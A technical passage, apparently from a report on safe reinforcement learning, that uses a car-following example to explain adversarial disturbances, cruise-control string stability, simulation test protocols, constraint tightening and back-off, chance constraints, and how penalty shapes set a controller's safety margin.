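Forces missing from the model can also act on the machine itself. In *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained controllers to balance a pole on a moving cart and to fly a simulated quadrotor within a band of heights. A second learned policy then pushed against the controller with up to half of the controller's maximum force, choosing the most harmful push at each moment. Two standard methods violated the limits substantially, one trained with a cost budget and the other with a hard constraint on every state. The hard constraint therefore did not protect the controller from the unmodeled forces. A third method, trained against the pushes, had no violations and performed about as well as the others without disturbances.

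This happens because the set of states from which the controller can still stay safe shrinks. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an object moving along a line towards a boundary. The controller can decelerate the object at up to 1 unit, and a disturbance can accelerate it towards the boundary at up to 0.5. From a speed of 1, the object needs half a unit of distance to stop without the disturbance and a whole unit with the disturbance at full strength. At that speed, an object 0.7 units from the boundary is still within the limit, but the controller cannot guarantee that it will stop in time. Similarly, the car with wet brakes is at 30 metres, but the set of safe states now begins at 41.3 metres, so the controller cannot prevent a collision once the leader brakes fully.

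In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) applied such tests to five safe-learning methods, which they trained in simulations built from recorded Waymo and nuPlan driving data. They added random noise to the readings of the simulated lidar, a laser distance sensor, and plotted average reward and cost over 500 traffic scenes at each noise level. Policies that also received a prediction of how soon they would next break a constraint coped better with the noise.

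Without noise, the effect of that prediction depended on the method and the data. It lowered one method's average cost from 2.0 to 1.5 on the Waymo scenes and raised another's from 2.5 to 5.2 on the nuPlan scenes. The cost counts collisions and departures from the road, so the tests measure accidents but reveal little about near misses. The noise was random, so the tests don't cover worst-case errors either.

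### Chains of cars

A controller can pass every test behind a single leader and still amplify speed changes in a line of identical cars. A line is string stable if a small change of speed shrinks as it passes from one car to the next, and string unstable if it grows. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) distinguishes string stability from local stability, which requires only that one follower settles behind a leader at constant speed. Locally stable cars can each brake slightly more than the car ahead, so that the excess accumulates along the line.

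The main field evidence comes from Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* They drove more than 1,200 miles with seven 2018 car models that had adaptive cruise control, fitted a model to each one, and found all seven string unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap setting. They then put seven identical cars, all at the shortest setting, behind a lead vehicle that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car slowed more than the one ahead, and the last dropped below 25 mph, where its cruise control switched off and the driver had to take over. The speed drop grew from 6 mph to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23% per car. According to the fitted model, the shortest setting on these cars gives a gap of 28.5 metres at 25 m/s, close to the 30 metres of the running example.

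Delay explains much of the growth. The target gap on these cars shrinks by 0.82 metres for each 1 m/s drop in speed, so when the leader slows by 6 mph (2.7 m/s), the target gap falls by 2.2 metres. The fitted sensing delay is 0.95 seconds. If the leader slows abruptly, the follower closes in by nearly 2.6 metres before it begins to respond. It is then too close, and can widen the gap only by driving more slowly than the leader for a while. The next car then has to react to a larger drop in speed.

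The strength of the response matters as well. In the model that Gunter and colleagues fitted, leaving out the delay, a car accelerates at

k(gap − G − Tv) + m(u − v),

where v is its speed, u is the leader's speed, G is the desired gap at a standstill and T is the time gap that the system adds to it. The constants k and m set how strongly the car corrects an error in the gap and a difference in speed. Applied to this model, the general stability condition in the review by Korbmacher and colleagues becomes

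kT² + 2mT ≥ 2.

The seven cars score between 0.30 and 0.59 at the shortest setting and between 0.56 and 0.90 at the longest. All these scores are far below 2, though every car scores higher at its longest setting. To reach 2, the car from the eight-vehicle test would need a T of about 2.5 seconds, or a response to speed differences three and a half times as strong. A delay makes the requirement harder to meet. For slow changes of speed, it has roughly the same effect as shortening T by the length of the delay. On this car the delay is longer than T, so the shortened T would be negative.

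The condition also shows that stability depends on how the threshold changes with speed. If a controller keeps exactly 30 metres at every speed, T is zero, so the left side is zero and no setting of k and m can make the line stable. The RSS minimum for two cars at equal speed is much better for stability because, around 25 m/s, it falls by about 1.7 metres for each 1 m/s drop in speed. A designer who replaces the formula with a fixed number to simplify the software would lose that advantage.

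Some of the evidence is less negative. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* that a 2015 electric car was unstable at both its shortest and longest settings, but some disturbances still died out in simulated lines of moderate length. Korbmacher and colleagues cite an analysis of European test data in which long gaps promoted stability and short gaps reduced it. They also describe a trial with seven cars on public roads, where lines of more than three or four became unstable enough to risk collisions. Radio links between cars allow shorter gaps, but only down to a point. In simulations for *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026), disturbances grew along the line at a time gap of 0.2 seconds and stopped growing above about 0.4 seconds.

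It is less clear whether human drivers do better. Zhou and colleagues report that in their steadiest scenario, speeds had a standard deviation of 5.9 km/h in the human line and 31.4 km/h in the simulated line with cruise control, at nearly the same average speed. But the simulated cars typically accelerated or braked at over 6 m/s² in that scenario and over 8 m/s² in another. This amounts to near-continuous emergency braking and is another reason not to rely on the size of the difference. Human drivers can be unstable too. In a 2008 experiment that Korbmacher and colleagues describe, 22 people driving around a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle. Gunter and colleagues did not compare commercial systems with human drivers, and they note that these systems might still amplify disturbances less than people do.

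A car that stays exactly at its safety limit depends on its assumption about how hard the car ahead can brake. Assuming 8 m/s² may be very cautious for the second car in a line but much less so for the eighth, because the cars between them have turned a gentle slowdown into a hard one. If those cars run the same software, the designer's own controller affects whether the assumption holds.

### A test protocol

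The table gives a starting point for the running example. In every case the leader brakes fully. The middle column shows what happens to a car that keeps 30 metres when one assumed value changes by 10%. The right-hand column shows how large the change must be before a car at 50 metres collides.

| Change | Impact speed from 30 m after a 10% change | Change needed for a collision from 50 m |
|---|---|---|
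| Follower brakes less hard | 8.2 m/s | 26% |
| Leader brakes harder | 6.5 m/s | 105% |
| True gap is shorter than the measured gap | 6.0 m/s | 40% |
| Reaction takes longer | 4.6 m/s | 113% |

The results are most sensitive to the follower's braking at both distances, so that value should get the most test runs. A full simulation test could proceed as follows.

1. Freeze the controller. Use the software and any learned policy exactly as they will enter service, with no retraining between tests. Run a comparison alongside it, such as the same car with a 50-metre gap or gaps from recorded human driving.

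2. Choose the situations. Include a full emergency stop after steady following, a cut-in and a gentle slowdown. Weak brakes show up only in the first, and growth along a line of cars is easiest to see in the last.

3. Perturb the sensors in several ways. Apply a constant error, a random error that changes at every step, and the most harmful error of the same size that a search can find. Run more than one kind of search, since the obvious one may miss the worst case.

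4. Add delay in steps of 0.1 seconds, up to at least one second. Delay the sensor readings and the brake commands separately, because software that compensates for one may not compensate for the other.

5. Reduce friction for the follower alone, then for both cars together. Set the range from brake tests on worn vehicles and from the roads where the cars will operate, including their slopes.

6. Change how other vehicles behave. Let the leader brake at up to at least 10 m/s², and run a line of at least eight cars with the same controller. Divide each car's drop in speed by the drop of the car ahead. A ratio that stays above 1 means that the disturbance is growing.

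7. Combine perturbations. From 50 metres, the car can stop with brakes at 5 m/s², and it can also stop with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. With both at once it hits the leader at about 2 m/s, because together they use up slightly more than its 20 metres of slack.

8. Judge every run by the true state of the simulation. A car whose sensor reads too long will record full compliance in its own log. Count violations of the minimum gap, recalculated with the actual braking values, and record collisions and impact speeds separately.

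9. Plot violations and collisions against the size of each perturbation, with enough runs at every point. If 300 independent runs produce no collision, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

The shape of each curve helps distinguish the two causes that Liu and colleagues' study does not separate. A curve that stays flat before rising indicates that the controller has slack, and the length of the flat part shows how large an error that slack absorbs. If the curve rises from the first step, the controller appears to have no slack. The steepness of the rise depends on the physics and on how sharply the controller reacts, so a steep curve calls for a smoother policy or better brakes as well as a longer gap.

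## Tightening the hard limit and choosing by how much

The most direct remedy is to give the controller a stricter limit than the rule states. For example, a car with weak brakes that crashes from 30 metres can stop in time from 50. But every extra metre reduces road capacity, so the designer has to justify each one.

### Holding a controller to its limit

Sometimes every option available to a planning controller would break a hard constraint, for instance just after another car has cut in. Many designers therefore allow violations but penalize them heavily. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) describes such a controller for chemical reactors, which subtracts a large multiple of any predicted violation from the score of each possible action.

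Learned controllers usually get their limit through a multiplier method, which uses a multiplier μ and a cost budget K.

1. Train the policy for a while on reward minus μ × cost, starting with μ at zero.

2. Measure the average cost over a batch of trips.

3. Add a small multiple of (average cost − K) to μ, without letting μ fall below zero.

4. Repeat until the cost and the multiplier settle.

In the car example, K is 5. If the small multiple is 0.1 and the policy averages a cost of 50, μ rises by 4.5 and short gaps become less attractive. If the policy then becomes so cautious that it averages 2, μ falls by 0.3 each round, and training moves the policy back towards short gaps. As long as the limit is active, the process can settle only at a cost of 5.

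Another family of methods restricts the policy updates. CPO makes only small changes, each time choosing the one that raises reward most while keeping the predicted cost within the budget. Projection methods first raise reward without regard to the budget, then move to the nearest policy predicted to meet it. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) criticizes both for their heavy computation, and CPO also for errors in approximating the cost.

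None of these methods restores a margin. A multiplier method pushes a cautious policy towards the limit, and replacing a forbidden policy with the nearest permitted one puts it on the boundary. Even if a 30-metre minimum is enforced perfectly, the controller leaves a gap of only 30 metres. With tightening, the controller settles on a stricter limit instead, and the difference between the two limits becomes its margin.

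### Sizing the margin for the car

The calculation has four steps.

1. Remove constant errors. If tests show that the radar always reads 1.5 metres too long, correct the reading or add 1.5 metres to the limit. The steps below assume a corrected radar.

2. Allow for random error with a quantile. Suppose the error in the measured gap follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. A car that holds its measured gap at 30 metres plus a margin is really closer than 30 metres whenever the error exceeds the margin. That happens 1% of the time with a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16 metres, and 0.1% of the time with 3.09 standard deviations, or 1.55 metres.

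3. Allow for uncertain parameters with the worst credible case. If the follower's brakes might deliver only 5 m/s² instead of 6, the RSS formula gives a minimum gap of 41.3 metres instead of 30.0.

4. Add the allowances. With a 1% rate of shortfalls, the limit becomes 41.3 + 1.16, or about 42.5 metres.

| Allowance | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 m | 2,570 |
| Random error, 1% shortfalls | 31.2 m | 2,490 |
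| Random error, 0.1% shortfalls | 31.5 m | 2,460 |
| Weak brakes | 41.3 m | 1,940 |
| Weak brakes and random error, 1% shortfalls | 42.5 m | 1,900 |

The allowance for the brakes is about ten times the allowance for random error, and it reduces the lane's capacity by almost a quarter. Reducing the rate of shortfalls tenfold requires only another 0.4 metres, whereas lowering the worst credible braking from 5 to 4.5 m/s² requires another 7.5 metres. A designer with a limited testing budget should therefore spend most of it on testing the brakes.

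The multiplier gives a quick estimate of how much a small margin reduces traffic flow. At about 75 cars an hour for each metre, a margin of 1.16 metres should reduce flow by 87 cars an hour, and the actual reduction is 83. For the 11.3-metre brake allowance, the same method gives about 850, but the actual reduction is 630 because each further metre reduces flow by less than the one before.

The gap depends on which conditions the designer treats as credible. If the leader might also brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the gap grows to 49.1 metres. If the follower might also take 0.75 seconds to react instead of 0.5, it grows to 58.3 metres, and the lane carries only about 1,420 cars an hour. Fleet records can show whether weak brakes, a slow reaction and a leader able to brake unusually hard ever occur together. If they practically never do, the designer can allow for the worst combination that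 does occur.

### Chance constraints and robust constraints

The allowance for random error comes from a chance constraint, which requires the controller to meet a limit with at least a given probability. The allowance for the brakes comes from a robust constraint, which requires the limit to hold for every parameter value in a given set. With δ for the permitted probability of a violation and d(b) for the minimum gap when the follower brakes at b, the two constraints are

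P(gap ≥ 30 m) ≥ 1 − δ

and

gap ≥ d(b) for every b from 5 to 6 m/s².

A robust constraint suits the brakes because a car with weak brakes has them on every trip. A 1% chance constraint over a fleet could therefore leave one car in a hundred unsafe every time it drives.

A chance constraint also has to state whether its probability applies to a single reading or a whole trip. A controller that takes ten readings a second makes 6,000 in ten minutes, so a 1% rate per reading means about 60 shortfalls per ten-minute trip. An approver may want 99% of trips to have no shortfall, which is a joint chance constraint. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) uses the standard method of splitting a joint constraint into individual ones. Each reading gets an equal share of the permitted 1%, or one chance in 600,000. That corresponds to 4.65 standard deviations,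 so the margin is 2.33 metres, only twice as long as before. The split is valid even if successive errors are related, because the probability of at least one shortfall can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities.

The weak point is the assumption that errors are normally distributed. At one chance in 600,000, rare faults, such as the radar briefly picking up a bridge instead of the car ahead, matter more than ordinary noise. A designer should check such a margin against a long record of real errors and handle gross faults separately.

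*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) explains that a designer can also turn a cost budget into a chance constraint. If the expected number of unsafe steps per trip is at most δ, the probability of any unsafe step on a trip is also at most δ. To guarantee that 99% of trips have no shortfall, the car's budget would have to fall from 5 per trip to 0.01, or a tenth of a second in every hundred trips.

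This conversion is stricter than necessary. A car that spends a minute below 30 metres on one trip in 200 satisfies the 1% chance constraint, but its average cost is 3 per trip, 300 times the converted budget. For long trips, using the stricter budget reduces the reward by at most about δ times that budget's multiplier. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain interpret the multiplier as a measure of how hard the constraint is to satisfy. They propose training directly on the probability instead, and derive the gradients this requires.

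### Back-off in chemical processes

Chemical engineers call tightening the limit "back-off". Suppose a reactor must stay below 420 kelvin and its temperature varies with a standard deviation of 2 kelvin. With an average of 420, the reactor would be over the limit half the time. With an average of 415.3, a back-off of 4.7 kelvin, it would be over the limit 1% of the time.

In *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) calculate an initial back-off as a high quantile of the limited quantity minus its mean. Less variation therefore means a smaller back-off, which is the reasoning behind "squeeze and shift". Engineers first reduce the variation, for instance with a better valve or a better-tuned controller, then move the average closer to the limit. In the car example, halving the standard deviation of the gap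 error reduces the 1% margin from 1.16 to 0.58 metres and recovers about 40 cars an hour. The smaller margin is adequate only while the variation stays small, so engineers should keep monitoring the variation after the shift and move the average back if a valve starts to stick.

For a learned controller, the variation depends partly on the policy, which can correct some disturbances and amplify others. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) notes that related planning methods find their back-offs by simulating the process and the controller together. Petsagkourakis and colleagues do the same for a learned policy.

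1. Train the policy with no back-off.

2. Simulate 1,000 runs with random starting conditions and process parameters, and calculate an initial back-off for every constraint at every time step.

3. Multiply the back-offs by a trial factor, retrain the policy and simulate again.

4. Count the runs in which no constraint was broken, adjust the factor and repeat until the share of such runs is as close as possible to the target. Their examples needed at most 13 rounds.

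They require 99% confidence that at least 99% of runs comply. With 1,000 runs, that allows at most two violations, although a policy with a true violation rate of 1% would average ten. Part of the margin therefore compensates for the limited number of simulations, and running more would shrink that part.

Petsagkourakis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated bioreactor in which microbes produce phycocyanin, a blue pigment. The constraints limit the nitrate concentration and the ratio of pigment to microbes. Almost half the runs broke a constraint without back-offs, and none did with them. The back-offs reduced the final pigment concentration only from 0.167 to 0.163.

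Pan and colleagues used the same bioreactor and added a harder case, a heat-producing reaction that must stay below 420 kelvin and 800 litres. Their controller uses neural networks to predict the worst future violation each action could lead to. They compare the problem to that of a driver accelerating towards a wall, who has to brake well before reaching it. The planning controller in the table uses the average parameter values and no back-off.

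| Process | Controller | Runs that broke a limit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioreactor | Learned, no back-off | 82% | 0.169 |
| Bioreactor | Learned, back-off for a 1% target | 1% | 0.166 |
| Bioreactor | Planning | 53% | 0.168 |
| Heated reactor | Learned, no back-off | 44% | 680 |
| Heated reactor | Learned, back-off for a 10% target | 9% | 532 |
| Heated reactor | Planning | 66% | 714 |

The back-off reduced the product by 2% in the bioreactor and 22% in the heated reactor, even though the heated reactor had the looser target. A designer therefore can't use the loss in one process to predict the loss in another. The comparison with planning is also uneven, since a planning controller could have used back-offs too. Still, the results show that a constraint without back-off is violated very often when the process varies randomly. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated chemical processes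 for testing controllers, likewise describes tightening as the general way to meet a joint chance constraint.

These back-offs cover only the variation the designers simulated. A larger back-off isn't always safer. Petsagkourakis and colleagues warn that an excessive one can leave no workable policy, and the fusion controller with the strictest threshold lost its plasma after it had no beam power left to cut.

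### Keeping a learned policy short of its budget

A designer can tighten a cost budget in the same way, such as by training the car with a budget of 3.5 per trip when the rule allows 5. In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this by setting the budget of the Constrained Decision Transformer to between 70% and 100% of the true limit. The transformer learns from a fixed set of recorded runs, and its inputs include a target reward and the remaining cost budget. The table gives average cost as a share of the true limit, so values above 1 are violations.

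| Task | Cost with the full budget | Cost with 70% of the budget | Reward with the full budget | Reward with 70% of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Car driving in a circle | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Simulated road, hard | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Simulated road, medium | 1.92 | 1.85 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

On the first three tasks, costs fell roughly in proportion to the budget. On the fourth, the policy had hardly responded to the original budget, so lowering it made little difference. Su and colleagues conclude that tightening is unreliable, but their evidence is weak because their main comparison lists a cost of only 0.75 for the same method on the fourth task's road.

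The paper's own method, B2R, changes the training data by discarding every recorded run that exceeded the limit and relabelling the rest as if each had started with exactly the permitted budget. If the limit is 25 and a run used 10, B2R adds 15 to its remaining budget at every step. The policy therefore learns to respond to a remaining budget of 25 with behaviour from runs that used anything up to 25.

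B2R met the limit in 35 of 38 tasks. Its average cost was 0.73 of the limit on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, 0.50 on a second set of robot tasks and 0.62 on simulated roads. The Constrained Decision Transformer averaged 1.06, 1.04 and 0.80. B2R earned less reward than that method on both sets of robot tasks but much more on the roads (0.72 against 0.42), so a margin doesn't always reduce reward.

The size of B2R's margin depends on how cautious the recorded runs were, and a designer can't set it directly. The paper's theoretical guarantee is also weak for realistic episode lengths and margins. For an episode of 1,000 steps that can each use at most 1 unit of the budget, even perfect predictions and a margin of 25 units only guarantee that the chance of exceeding the budget is at most 73%.

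IP3O, the method of Hazra and colleagues, rewards the policy for leaving some of its budget unused. Let x be the cost minus the budget, which is negative when the policy is under budget. IP3O subtracts η × P(x) from the reward, where

P(x) = x if x ≥ 0,

P(x) = α(e^(x/α) − 1) if x < 0.

Below the budget, P is negative, so subtracting it adds a bonus. The bonus levels off as more budget goes unused, which prevents the policy from giving up its task just to stay safe. If one more unit of cost earns λ points of reward, the policy stops where the bonus it would lose equals that gain, which leaves

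α × ln(η ÷ λ)

units unused. Hazra and colleagues set η to 20. If λ is 1, the margin is 0.3 units for α = 0.1, 1.5 units for α = 0.5 and 3 units for α = 1. These figures are only illustrative, because λ differs between tasks and changes during training.

The experiments fit this pattern. With α = 0.1, two simulated running robots earned more reward but often exceeded their cost limit of 25. Compliance was best at α = 0.5, and raising α further helped little. Compared with eight other safe-learning methods, IP3O had the lowest violations overall on two of three sets of tasks. On the third, where Hazra and colleagues used α = 0.1, its violations were slightly higher than the best method's.

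They also present a theorem that IP3O has the same best policies as the original constrained problem when η is large enough. This can't be right when the limit is active, because the original problem's best policy uses the whole budget and IP3O's stops short of it. That difference is why a designer who wants a margin would use IP3O.

### Would other drivers fill a longer gap?

A common objection to longer gaps is that other drivers will cut into them, leaving the automated car closer to a vehicle than before. Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, tested part of this objection on recordings of 2,442 vehicles on a Los Angeles boulevard and 6,101 on a motorway. They left the recorded movements unchanged and calculated the safe distance twice, assuming a reaction time of two seconds for a human driver and 0.3 seconds for an automated car.

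| Situation | Too close with a 2 s reaction | Too close with a 0.3 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Following, boulevard | 52% | 3% |
| Following, motorway | 61% | 1% |
| Just after a cut-in, boulevard | 48% | 11% |
| Just after a cut-in, motorway | 79% | 14% |

Althoff and Lösch conclude that automated cars can keep a safe distance without disrupting traffic. They also find that other drivers cut in even when the gap is short. Just before a cut-in, 24% of the gaps on the boulevard and 29% on the motorway were already too short for a human driver.

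The test doesn't show whether longer gaps attract more cut-ins, because the simulated cars kept the gaps that people had left. It also assumes equal brakes, so two cars at 25 m/s with a 0.3-second reaction time need a gap of only 7.5 metres. With the unequal brakes of the running example, they would need 23 metres, and far more of the recorded gaps would have been too short.

A longer gap also leaves more room after a cut-in. If a five-metre car moves into the middle of a 41.3-metre gap, the follower has 18.2 metres left, compared with 12.5 metres if the gap was 30. If the follower then drives 2 m/s slower than the car ahead, it gets back to 30 metres in about 6 seconds instead of 9. The longer gap therefore reduces the total time spent below 30 metres unless it attracts about 50% more cut-ins. A manufacturer could compare the number of cut-ins by running the same cars on the same route at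 both settings.

### Counting the same hazard twice

If a regulator has already allowed for wet brakes by setting a minimum of 41.3 metres, an engineer who adds 11.3 metres for wet brakes ends up with 52.6. The lane's capacity then falls by another 380 cars an hour because of a hazard the rule already covers. Both may be acting reasonably, since neither knows what the other has included.

The 30-metre minimum already contains an allowance of this kind. RSS assumes that the follower accelerates throughout its reaction time, which adds 4.5 metres in the running example. If the manufacturer can prove that its car never accelerates in that situation, those 4.5 metres can cover sensor error.

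A shared list of margins can prevent double counting. For each hazard, it should give the size of the allowance in metres, the evidence for the allowance, and whether it is part of the rule or the controller. The list also reveals hazards that nobody has covered because each side assumed the other had.

### Margins that follow the conditions

A fixed margin is too long on a dry road and too short on ice. Suppose that on nine days out of ten, a car can establish that its brakes deliver at least 5.8 m/s². On those days it needs a gap of only 32.0 metres, before any allowance for sensor error. If it keeps 41.3 metres on the remaining days, the lane carries an average of about 2,390 cars an hour, compared with 1,940 if it keeps 41.3 metres every day.

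Safety then depends on the car recognizing the conditions correctly. If it mistakes a wet day for a dry one and its brakes deliver only 5 m/s², its gap is 9.3 metres too short in the worst case and it hits the leader at 9.7 m/s. The car should therefore keep the longer gap by default and shorten it only when it has positive evidence of good brakes. Koopman and colleagues' proposal to divide operating conditions into small sets, each with its own minimum gap, needs the same default.

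Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, varies the margin according to how fast the surroundings are changing. His system predicts the coming change in traffic and divides it by the largest change from which the controller has reliably recovered in the past. When this ratio r exceeds 1, the limit on predicted risk becomes

normal limit − λ(r − 1),

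where λ sets the strength of the tightening. The system also blocks actions above the new limit and penalizes risky ones during training.

In a simulated motorway merge with changing traffic, the controller with a varying margin had a violation rate of 4.4% in the 1,000 steps after each change, compared with 6.9% for a controller with no safety mechanism. This doesn't show that a varying margin is better than a fixed one. Traffic had an even chance of changing at every step, so each 1,000-step period contained hundreds of further changes. Tomashevskiy doesn't report how well the cars performed their task, so the margin's effect on performance is unknown.

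### Calibrating RSS on human driving

Another way to choose the gap is to fit the values in the RSS formula to recorded human driving. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (Huang, Elli and colleagues, 2021) proposes an optimization method for this and evaluates the result on driving data from Los Angeles. The method uses both ordinary and safety-critical driving and doesn't need many recorded collisions. A car calibrated this way should fit in with the traffic around it, which may also reduce cut-ins.

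The gaps alone can't determine the values. The median Michigan driver's average gap of 34.8 metres at 25 m/s fits the running example equally well if the follower brakes at 5.5 m/s² instead of 6, if the reaction takes 0.64 seconds instead of 0.5, or if the leader brakes at 9.1 m/s² instead of 8. Data at other speeds narrow the choice, but people don't choose their gaps by calculating stopping distances, so the fitted values may not describe any real brakes.

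Calibrating a controller to human driving can also turn the human average into the controller's limit. A controller that keeps exactly 34.8 metres may match typical traffic, but it is too close for a full emergency stop if the car brakes at 5 m/s². The driver at the 75th percentile keeps an average gap of 40.0 metres, close to the 41.3 metres needed at that braking rate, but the data do not guarantee a similar match for another car or road.

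The braking and reaction values should therefore come from tests of the vehicle itself. Human data are more useful for estimating how hard the vehicles ahead brake and for checking whether other drivers will tolerate the resulting gap. If the calculated gap is much longer than the gaps people leave on the same road, the manufacturer can improve the brakes, shorten the reaction time or lower the speed before considering a smaller margin. Lowering the speed to 20 m/s, for example, reduces the gap needed by the car with weak brakes to 29.4 metres.

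## Shaping penalties so that the controller stays inside the limit

Penalty shaping can also restore a margin without changing the 30-metre limit. But several common penalties create no margin, and some leave the car permanently in violation of the limit. The outcome depends on the shape of the penalty and on how much reward the controller gets for driving closer.

### Where each penalty puts the car

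Suppose each metre closer adds p points to the reward and nothing else in the reward depends on the gap. The car keeps closing in as long as the next metre adds less than p points of penalty.

A step penalty subtracts a fixed number of points whenever the gap is under 30 metres. The car can close to 30 metres without penalty, but just below that it gains almost nothing more and loses the whole penalty. The best gap is therefore exactly 30 metres, provided the penalty is larger than anything the car could gain by going much closer. With p = 1, a penalty of 10 points is too small, because at 19 metres the car has gained 11 points and lost 10. A penalty of 100 points is enough. The fusion controller's reward had a similar drop at its threshold.

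A linear penalty subtracts w points for each metre short of 30, while each metre closer earns the car p points. The car stops at exactly 30 metres if w is larger than p, and drives as close as it can if w is smaller. The threshold slope, p, equals the Lagrange multiplier of the corresponding hard limit. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, for learned policies in general, a sufficiently steep linear penalty gives the penalized problem the same best solutions as the constrained one.

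A quadratic penalty subtracts ws² points when the car is s metres short. The next metre then costs about 2ws points, which is zero at the limit itself. The car therefore goes past the limit until 2ws = p, leaving a violation of

s = p ÷ 2w.

With p = 1, raising the weight from 0.5 to 50 reduces the car's shortfall from one metre to one centimetre. No finite weight removes the violation completely. In *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021) compare this kind of penalty to a proportional controller, which corrects in proportion to the error and so needs some error to keep correcting. They add that a small weight leaves serious violations, while a large one makes training oscillate.

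*Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (Kumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses a quadratic penalty for speeding, with a limit of 15 m/s and a weight of 2. A car that keeps up with a leader driving at 16 m/s loses only 2 × (1 ÷ 15)², or about 0.009 points per step. The reward for staying at the right distance is up to 1.5 points per step, so these weights favour following the speeding leader.

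A logarithmic barrier adds m × ln(slack) to the reward, a term that falls without bound as the slack approaches zero. At a slack of x metres, closing in by another metre costs about m ÷ x points. Setting this equal to p gives a margin of

x = m ÷ p.

With p = 1 and m = 5, the car keeps 35 metres. Its margin is m ÷ p metres and it loses p points for each of them, so it loses m points in total, whatever p is. *CLARA* (2021), a method for allocating network resources, has a matching bound for learned policies. The barriers reduce the reward by at most the number of constraints times the barrier weight.

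| Penalty | Best gap if a metre earns 1 point | Best gap if a metre earns 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Step of 100 points | 30 m | 30 m |
| Linear, 1.5 points per metre short | 30 m | As close as possible |
| Linear, 100 points per metre short | 30 m | 30 m |
| Quadratic, 0.5 points per square metre | 29 m | 28 m |
| Logarithmic barrier, weight 5 | 35 m | 32.5 m |

Only the barrier leaves a margin, and the margin halves when the incentive to drive closer doubles.

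Most researchers who use barriers regard this margin as an error. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) call it a bias that lowers reward, and they designed a penalty that recedes as the policy approaches the limit, so that no margin remains at the end. *IPO* (2019) illustrates its barrier with weights of 1/20 and 1/50, and the smaller weight approximates a hard limit better. *CSPO* (2026) notes that a smaller weight also makes the gradients steeper near the boundary, and *CLARA* warns of large fluctuations there. Weights from this literature are therefore a poor choice for a designer who wants a margin. The barrier in these methods also usually applies to the average cost of a trip, so the margin is measured in unused cost budget rather than metres of gap.

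A linear penalty can also start before the limit. If it starts at 35 metres with a slope above p, the car keeps exactly 35 metres, as it would with a tightened hard limit.

### How noise creates a margin

The table assumes that the car achieves exactly the gap it aims for. In practice its distance sensor makes errors, so even a linear penalty that starts at 30 metres can produce a margin.

Suppose the car aims for a gap slightly above 30 metres and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, as in the section on tightening. If the car aims one centimetre further back, it loses 0.01p points for certain. It saves 0.01w points of penalty, but only at moments when the true gap is below 30 metres. If q is the probability of such a shortfall, the gain and loss balance when wq = p, so

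q = p ÷ w.

The slope therefore determines how often the car breaks the limit, and the size of the errors determines how many metres of margin the car needs to keep to that rate.

| Slope w | Time below 30 m | Margin with an error of 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25p | 80% | −0.42 m |
| 2p | 50% | 0 m |
| 10p | 10% | 0.64 m |
| 100p | 1% | 1.16 m |
| 1,000p | 0.1% | 1.55 m |

A penalty slope of 1.25p keeps a car with a perfect sensor at the limit, but a car with ordinary sensor errors spends most of its time below the limit. With a slope of w = 100p, the margin is 1.16 metres, the same as the quantile method gives for a 1% shortfall rate. If p, the value of a metre, doubles and the slope stays the same, the shortfall rate rises to 2% and the margin shrinks only to 1.03 metres. With realistic noise, a steep linear penalty is thus much less sensitive to changes in the reward than a barrier.

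Other penalty shapes also produce margins under noise. With p = 1, a step penalty of 100 points gives a margin of 1.48 metres, and a quadratic penalty with a weight of 100 gives 0.97 metres. A pure logarithmic barrier doesn't work here, because it is undefined below 30 metres and normally distributed errors will sometimes put the car there.

A controller trained in a noise-free simulator learns no margin under any step or linear penalty that holds it at 30 metres. On the road it aims for exactly 30 metres, and errors put it below the limit about half the time. Peng and colleagues similarly say that when a limit holds only on average, a controller violates it roughly 50% of the time. Training with too little noise leaves the controller with too small a margin. If the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and the real ones 1 metre, a controller trained with w = 100p breaks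 the limit 12% of the time instead of 1%.

The designer also has to calculate the penalty from the true gap in the simulator. If the penalty is based on the sensor's reading instead, a controller that holds the reading at 30 metres never incurs a penalty, so it does not learn to keep a margin, however much noise the simulator adds.

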